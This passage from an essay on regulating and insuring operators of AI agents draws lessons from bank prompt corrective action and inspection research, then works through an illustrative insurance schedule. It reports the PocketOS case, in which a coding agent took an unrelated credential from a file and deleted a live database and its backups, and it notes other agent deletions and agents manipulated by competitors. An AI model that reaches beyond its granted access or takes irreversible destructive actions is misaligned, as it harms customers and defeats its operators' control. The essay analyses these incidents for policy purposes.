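American bank supervision has tested mandatory tightening on a large scale. In the 1980s supervisors often let insolvent banks stay open, which many people thought had increased the eventual losses. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls.

By the law's simplest measure, a bank whose capital is below 4% of its assets must produce a plan to rebuild that capital. It also faces restrictions on growth, dividends, bonuses and the like, and these restrictions get stricter as capital falls further. Once a bank's tangible equity, which excludes assets such as goodwill, falls to 2% of its total assets, regulators must normally close it within 90 days.

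The system had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first triggering the rule. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower under the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

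This comparison can't detect every benefit, because it leaves out any bank the rule saved. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid falling below the thresholds. Federal regulators also said the rule helped state officials close banks despite pressure to delay.

Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared the crisis with the one before the law. They concluded that the rule and higher capital requirements together probably helped reduce the number of failures. But the fund's losses on failed banks rose from about 14% of the banks' assets in 1986–92 to about 24% in 2007–13.

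Supervisors had followed the rule. In the quarter before failure, the average bank's capital was about 1.5% of assets, compared with minus 1.5% in the earlier crisis. But a failed bank's assets were typically worth only 75–85% of the value stated in its accounts. Suppose a bank reports assets of $100 million and debts of $98.5 million. If the assets are really worth $82 million, closing the bank leaves a gap of $16.5 million. To avoid any loss, the regulator would have had to close it while its accounts still showed capital of 18% of assets, and a regulator using that threshold would also close most healthy banks.

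Supervisors usually knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in their last two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. So the automatic rule took effect late because capital fell late, and officials who saw the problem in time often didn't use their discretion. *When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimated that delays in closing 433 banks cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the total cost of closing them.

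GAO has recommended that Congress add earlier triggers, such as poor management or too many loans of one kind. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted.

Earlier triggers would produce more false positives. The existing rule produces few, since only 30 of the 569 banks were still open, adequately capitalised and off the FDIC's problem list at the end of the period. Bad loans give an earlier but weaker warning. In GAO's model, a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%, so more than nine in ten such banks would survive the year. That risk is high enough to justify an inspection or a limit on growth, but not closure.

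### Stricter and more lenient examiners

Comparing strictly supervised banks with others is difficult because supervisors are stricter with banks that are already in trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, avoided this problem by using the rotation between federal and state examiners. Early in the financial crisis, the schedule gave some banks a tougher federal examiner more or less by chance. Supervisors then had too few staff to start afresh at every bank, so the banks they had already identified as troubled kept getting the most attention.

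In a 2026 presentation of the study, Correia and colleagues reported that strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the average chance of 3.4%. Failing banks closed about 432 days sooner, and the fund's loss, which averaged 22% of assets, was about nine percentage points lower. The loss estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 116 failures. Part of the reduction may also have occurred only because strict examiners closed some healthier banks.

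Strictness hurt borrowers, as loans at strictly supervised banks grew by about six percentage points less from 2008 to 2013. But leniency may only postpone that harm. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* studied the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when some American states went easier on troubled lenders than others did. The lenient states had more lending at first, but their credit and output fell more after the leniency ended in 1989.

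The study also shows how much an apparently automatic rule depends on judgment. Examiners often make a bank restate its accounts after an inspection, and these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. An examiner's valuation of the loans therefore helps determine when the bank's capital falls to 2%, the level at which the law prescribes action. If operators of agents faced a rule triggered by serious incidents, whoever grades the incidents would have similar influence.

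Bank examiners' judgment contains useful information. Correia and colleagues compared how well examiners' ratings and a model based on banks' accounts predicted failures. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that wouldn't, the ratings identified the one that would fail 96% of the time and the model 94%. For failures between four and five years ahead, the model did better, at 78% to the ratings' 66%. Officials may therefore be better at judging immediate danger than slow deterioration, where a formula can help.

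Discretion can also work better with limits. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that examiners' ratings predicted a bank's later health better than a simple model did, but varied with the examiner. Moderate limits on how examiners weighted the subjective parts of a rating made the predictions more accurate and reduced disagreement. These results favour guided discretion over both automatic rules and unlimited discretion, at least for judging how risky a firm is.

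### Choosing whom to inspect in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested discretion at an earlier stage, when a regulator decides which plants to inspect. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

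Plants that received extra, random inspections complied only slightly more than other plants. These inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own, which targeted plants it expected to be dirty. Under the regulator's usual approach, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it thought dirtiest might receive ten.

Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect, and used the experiment to estimate the model. In their simulations, an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty.

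Even poor information can help a lot when serious violators are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 operators are careless, and customer complaints point to 20 operators, including 6 of the careless ones. Inspecting those 20 finds a careless operator 30% of the time, compared with 10% for random inspections. But an inspector who relied only on complaints would never visit the other 4 careless operators, so it makes sense to keep some inspections random.

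The experiment supports letting officials choose whom to inspect, but it provides no evidence that they should also be free to choose the penalty. Favouritism and lobbying do more damage when officials set penalties than when they choose inspections.

Combining targeted inspections with an automatic penalty also puts operators that are inspected more often at a disadvantage. If each visit has a 10% chance of finding a minor violation, an operator with one visit a year has a 10% chance of a recorded violation, while an equally careful operator with ten visits has a 65% chance of at least one. A formula that counts violations should therefore adjust for the number of inspections. Otherwise, a regulator that inspects an operator more often because it suspects a problem will probably find more violations, which will seem to confirm its suspicion.

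### Hearings, appeals and the burden of proof

Banking law treats measured facts and judgments differently. A bank moves to a lower category when its capital ratio falls, but a regulator that wants to treat a bank as if it were in a lower category because of unsafe practices must first give the bank notice and the opportunity for a hearing. A rule for agents could likewise impose an immediate limit when a log shows that an agent deleted a protected database, but require a hearing before acting on a claim that the operator supervised its agent badly.

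When the danger is too great to wait for a hearing, the regulator can impose a temporary limit first, with a hearing soon afterwards, as happens with driverless cars in California. The regulator should need only reasonable grounds for the temporary limit. Before imposing anything lasting, it should have to prove that the incident happened and that the operator was at fault.

The operator should have to prove what it is best placed to know, for example that it has repaired the fault. If it can't produce logs it was supposed to keep, the regulator could presume the missing logs would have supported the case against it. FINRA goes further by presuming that a firm should pay the maximum deposit. That presumption is easier to defend for a firm with several events on its record than for one with a single disputed incident.

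Suspending a penalty during an appeal gives every operator a reason to appeal, if only to delay the penalty, but enforcing it can put a small firm out of business before it wins. An operator could pay a disputed surcharge into escrow and get it back with interest if it wins. A limit on permissions could stay in place while an independent panel decides the appeal within a few weeks.

Exceptions to automatic rules need rules too. A bank's main regulator can avoid the 90-day closure requirement only if the FDIC agrees and both document why another course would better limit the deposit insurance fund's long-term losses. This lets regulators use judgment but requires them to justify inaction. Publishing their reasons would make it even harder to grant favours.

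An order that restricts an agent should also name the test the repaired agent has to pass for the restriction to end, and the date by which the regulator will respond to the results. Without a deadline, a slow regulator can turn a two-week restriction into a six-month one. Restoring permissions automatically when the regulator misses its deadline would be risky if the agent is dangerous, but the operator could at least have a right to a quick hearing.

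### How long an incident should count

A longer look-back period makes a first incident more expensive but can weaken the incentive to avoid a second. Suppose an operator pays an extra $30,000 a year for as long as it has any incident within the period. One incident then costs $30,000 if the period is one year, $90,000 if it is three and $300,000 if it is ten.

A second incident a year after the first costs only $30,000 under any of these periods, because it just postpones the return to normal terms by a year. Under the ten-year period, the operator wouldn't pay that $30,000 until nine years after the second incident. If it expected to close or sell the business before then, the second incident would cost it nothing in surcharges.

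Charging for each incident separately fixes this, and reducing the charge each year rewards the operator early for improving. A surcharge of $50,000 that halves each year and ends after three years costs $87,500, nearly as much as three flat payments of $30,000. More than half is due in the first year, when the operator is most likely to still be in business. A second incident would add another $87,500.

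If incidents count against an operator for only a short period, there is less evidence for telling carelessness from luck, and an operator can wait out a one-year period by pausing its agents. An incident should therefore expire only after the operator has completed a stated amount of real work without another one. Very long periods give operators more reason to hide incidents or start again under a new name, and penalize them for models they no longer use.

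### Containing first and judging later

The main advantage of automatic rules is speed, and the main drawback is the harm done by mistakes. One option is to contain an agent automatically for a short time but require a finding of fault before any lasting penalty. For example, an agent's spending limit might drop immediately after an incident and stay lower for two weeks while investigators work out what happened.

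The false-positive example shows that a trigger too unreliable to justify a long suspension can still justify a short limit. If any incident triggered a two-week limit that cost each operator $2,000, the 1,220 sanctioned operators would lose about $2.4 million in total. To offset that loss, the limits would have to prevent about $7,700 of harm for each of the 316 careless operators among them. If the same incidents triggered a one-year suspension that cost each operator $300,000, the suspensions would have to prevent nearly $1.2 million of harm per careless operator.

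Supporters of automatic rules could object that this leaves the important decision to officials, who will hesitate as bank supervisors did. A deadline would help. The limit would end unless the regulator made a finding or published reasons for extending it, and everyone could see that the regulator had let it end. Penalties could also follow a published schedule once the regulator had established what happened. Officials would still judge whether the operator was at fault, but they would have much less room to bargain over the consequences.

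Supporters of discretion could object that even two weeks is too long for some customers. The dialysis patients still need transport, so containment for that agent should mean that a person approves each booking or the operator reverts to an earlier version. The regulator and operator would have to agree on this fallback before the agent started work, because nobody can design one well in the hour after an incident.

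Attackers could also exploit automatic containment. For example, a competitor could trick an agent into breaking a rule to slow its owner's business down. Requiring harm or a clear breach in a tamper-evident log, not just complaints, would make this harder. It wouldn't stop a competitor that actually makes the agent misbehave, but an agent that a stranger can manipulate so easily probably needs containing anyway.

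The split works badly for small, frequent losses. The large refund operator in the earlier example had 72 incidents in three years, costing about $500 each. If a hearing cost $1,000, holding one for every incident would cost $72,000 to deal with about $36,000 of harm. For losses like these, an insurer should apply its premium formula automatically, check a random sample of the claims, and let the operator dispute any it thinks are wrong.

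## A worked schedule for one operator of AI agents

Suppose a company sells booking software to 200 small vehicle-rental firms and uses agents to change bookings, issue refunds and maintain its database. The figures for this operator and its terms are illustrative, though the loss sizes and the insurance limit are loosely based on reported incidents and policies.

| | |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 50,000 a month |
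| Money handled | $1 million a month, or about $33,000 a day |
| Profit before insurance | $10,000 a month |
| Assets | $500,000, including its deposit |
| Class average for small errors | 10 per million tasks, at $500 each |
| Class average for severe incidents | 3.6% chance a year, at $250,000 each |

### What a severe incident might cost

The severe incident is modelled on the one at PocketOS, which also sells software to car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete data at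 the hosting company, Railway. The agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same place.

The latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect vehicles and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The final loss may have been smaller than Crane described, because Railway still couldn't say at the time whether it could recover the data.

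Crane put no dollar figure on the damage. If each of 200 rental firms lost $1,000 in bookings and staff time, and rebuilding the data cost $50,000, the total would be $250,000. That is high compared with the few other figures available. Crane mentions a deletion at another company that cost $57,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assumes average assets at risk ranging from $2,000, for a customer whose agents mostly read documents, to $250,000, for one whose agents run financial operations.

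The number of files deleted is a poor guide to the cost of a deletion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An insurer would still need to know what was in the files and whether copies existed.

### The starting terms

With average results, the operator would make six small errors a year, costing a total of $3,000, and its expected severe loss would be $9,000 (3.6% of $250,000). If the insurer's margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $12,000/0.8, or $15,000 a year.

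The policy covers both the operator's own losses and claims by its customers. Cowbell plans to sell this type of policy to small American firms from January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), Cowbell's policy will apply when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, even if no attacker is involved. The policy in this schedule has a limit of $500,000. Salangsang warns that a cyber insurance programme with a headline limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

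The operator's agents can pay out up to $40,000 a day, and the operator deposits the same amount to cover losses that the insurance doesn't. After an incident, its terms change as follows:

- Small errors affect only the premium.
- A severe incident caused by the operator's own settings or supervision raises the premium and doubles the deposit for three years. The agents lose the power they misused, and their daily limit falls to $20,000 until the repaired agents pass a test, which takes a month.
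- A severe incident caused by a fault in the underlying model halves the daily limit for two weeks while the operator returns to an earlier version.
- A new company gets the starting terms unless the insurer connects it to an earlier one.

The four cases then give these terms:

| Case | Premium factor | Annual premium | Deposit | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 1.00 | $15,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
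| Twelve extra small errors | 1.14 | $17,045 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| One severe incident, operator at fault | 1.52 | $22,743 | $80,000 | $20,000 for a month |
| Severe incident from a model fault | 1.00 | $15,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 for two weeks |
| Owner returns under a new name, undetected | 1.00 | $15,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

### Several small errors

The operator makes six small errors a year for two years, which is average, and then 18 in the third. It has now made 30 errors in 1.8 million tasks, or 16.7 per million. That much activity has a credibility of 0.82, so the insurer's estimate rises from 10 errors per million to 15.5, and the premium rises by $2,045 a year.

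Over the three years that the errors count, the operator pays an extra $6,136, slightly more than the $6,000 the errors cost. Preventing one error therefore saves it about $511. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assumes that reviewing a customer-support case costs $45. At that price, review saves the operator money only if at least one in 11 reviewed tasks contains an error, but the class average is one in 100,000. The operator should look for a cheap software check instead, and the insurer has no good reason to require review of every refund.

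### One severe incident after a clean record

Suppose an agent deletes the booking database because the operator gave it access it didn't need. With one severe incident in three years, the estimated annual chance of another rises from 3.6% to 6.1%. A record of three years has a credibility of only 0.08 here, because severe incidents are so rare. (Three clean years would have justified a discount of about 6%, which the schedule ignores for simplicity.)

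The higher premium costs the operator $23,229 over three years. If its cost of capital is 10% a year, the extra $40,000 in the deposit costs another $12,000. The lower daily limit stops the agents from handling about 40% of their usual business for a month, which costs $4,000. The total is about $39,200, or 16% of the loss. With the mix of careful and careless operators used earlier, about half of those on these terms would be careful operators that had bad luck.

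Narrower access rights and separate backups might cost $10,000 a year and cut a careless operator's chance of a severe incident from 10% to 2%. That would prevent $20,000 of expected harm a year. But avoiding worse terms is worth only about $3,100 a year to the operator (8% of $39,200), so the operator won't pay for these precautions.

The insurer could solve this by checking the precautions. The fair premium for a 2% risk is $25,000 a year lower than for a 10% risk, so a discount for verified precautions would easily cover their cost. If the insurer can't verify the precautions, it could make the operator bear about the first $95,000 of a severe loss, secured by a larger deposit.

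Reviewing only an agent's riskiest steps may also cost less than reviewing everything. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tested this on 1,000 recorded coding runs, sending a run to review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. This rule sent 18.8% of the runs to review and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which flagged every deletion, database change or financial action, sent 25.7% to review and left that average at about $5,000. The losses came from assumed scenarios, so the comparison between the rules is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

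### A fault in the model

Now suppose the operator has two clean years and then loses its database because of a faulty model update. As in the earlier example, the update gives every operator an additional 30% chance of a severe incident that year. The operator's estimated chance of a severe incident from its own mistakes stays at about 3.6%, and its premium factor stays at 1.00.

The insurer has a much bigger problem. If it covers 1,000 similar operators, about 300 of them claim $250,000 each. The total is $75 million, or five years of premiums. Adding customers doesn't solve this. Using a formula from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, suppose a shared fault has a yearly probability q and raises the average loss per customer by D. However many customers the insurer has, the standard deviation of its average loss per customer can't fall below

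$$D\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

With q at 2% and D at $75,000, this is $10,500. If severe incidents were independent, the standard deviation across 1,000 customers would be only about $1,500, and would keep falling as the insurer added customers.

Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures by upstream model providers for now. They add that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without logs good enough to determine what caused the loss. An executive at the broker Aon, cited by Salangsang, said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error. At $250,000 each, those claims would total $2.5 billion.

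With the exclusion, this operator has to pay the $250,000 out of its own $500,000, so it has a strong reason to limit the damage. Suppose separate backups would cut the loss to $50,000. With a 2% chance of a faulty update and a 30% chance of being hit by it, the backups would save the operator an average of $1,200 a year from this risk alone. If insurance covered the loss and the premium didn't rise, the backups would save it almost nothing. But with the exclusion, an operator with few assets would leave its customers unpaid.

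### An owner who closes and returns

After the severe incident in the second case, the owner could close the company and open another. Suppose this costs $5,000 in setup and $15,000 in lost profit while customers move to the new company. The owner would lose $20,000 but avoid $39,200 of worse terms, for a net gain of about $19,200.

If the insurer connects the two companies, it restores the old terms and the owner has wasted the $20,000. Leaving isn't worthwhile if the chance of this exceeds 49%, even without a penalty for false answers.

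The insurer can't safely replace these checks with an agent's public ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most identities registered under the ERC-8004 standard were placeholders, and that people widely used fake identities to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains studied. It recommends accepting feedback only when it is tied to a verifiable transaction, and making ratings more expensive to influence as the stakes rise.

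The $40,000 deposit does protect against an owner who runs off with one day's money. Even if the owner could take all of it and re-enter for free, the stake threshold from Gatta and colleagues would be about 97% of that money, and the deposit is 100%. But if nobody noticed for two days, the owner could take $80,000 and lose only the deposit.

### Where the schedule fails

The insurance and the operator's assets together can pay at most $1 million. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an incident that erased months of work on a finished season. If an agent run by this operator destroyed work that cost $2 million to replace, half of the loss would go unpaid, or three-quarters if the policy excluded the cause. Raising premiums afterwards would make no difference, because the operator would be bankrupt. The insurer therefore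 has to prevent such losses by keeping the agent away from anything so valuable, or by requiring a backup that the agent can't reach.

Many operators also have too little history for the premium formula to matter. One that runs 2,000 tasks a month has a credibility of 0.15, so an extra $500 error adds only about $95 to its premiums. The larger operator has a similar problem if it changes models often. If only the last four months count, its credibility for small errors falls from 0.82 to 0.33, and an extra error costs it $208 instead of $511.

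Insurers of driverless cars face the same difficulty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) points out that any software update can change how often claims occur. It proposes supplementing a limited claims record with data from the operator's other cities and software versions, and from human drivers in similar areas. An insurer of agents could use results from other operators running the same model. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera has gathered 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but an insurer would need exposure figures to turn that count into a rate.

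An annual average can also hide one very risky job. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the example of an agent that changed a live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure was 22%, with $29,200 at stake, and the premium for that job alone was $12,324. This operator pays $15,000 for a year of ordinary work, so its policy would need to exclude such jobs or price them separately.

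A start-up with $10,000 in cash can't post a $40,000 deposit. The insurer could let it start with a $10,000 deposit and a $10,000 daily limit, and raise the limit by a dollar for every dollar the start-up adds to the deposit. If the start-up's profit is proportional to the money it handles and it deposits all of it, its limit grows by 30% a month. After five months, the limit exceeds $37,000, enough for an average day at the larger operator. The start-up would earn about $23,000 less over those months than if it had begun at full size.

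Applying the same slow start to every newcomer would also raise the cost of returning under a new name from $20,000 to about $43,000, more than the $39,200 the owner would avoid. Honest newcomers that could afford the full deposit would lose the extra $23,000 too, unless the insurer exempted those that proved they were new.

### Which inputs matter most

So far, the insurer has always learned about the incident. In practice, an operator considering whether to take care also has to allow for the chance that nobody finds out, and for its option to leave:

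$$\text{expected cost of a severe incident} = \text{detection rate} \times \min(\text{cost of staying},\ \text{cost of re-entry})$$

Suppose the insurer learns of half of all severe incidents, re-entry costs $20,000 and incidents count for three years. The expected cost is then $10,000. Halving and doubling each input in turn gives:

| Input changed | Halved | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
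| **The owner can escape the record** | | | |
| Detection rate (50%) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of re-entry ($20,000) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $19,600 |
| Look-back period (3 years) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **The record always follows the owner** | | | |
| Detection rate (50%) | $9,800 | $19,600 | $39,200 |
| Look-back period (3 years) | $11,400 | $19,600 | $32,800 |

Detection changes the result most, though only slightly more than re-entry does when the owner can escape. It also varies widely in practice, as it did across Hua and colleagues' tests. Re-entry could matter more in markets where a new identity is cheap. If a new identity cost $1,000, the expected cost of a severe incident would fall to $500.

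The look-back period has no effect over this range while re-entry costs $20,000, because the owner would leave and re-enter rather than pay more than that. It matters once the record follows the owner. But if doubling it to six years led operators to hide more incidents, and detection fell from 50% to 30%, the expected cost would stay almost the same, at about $19,700.
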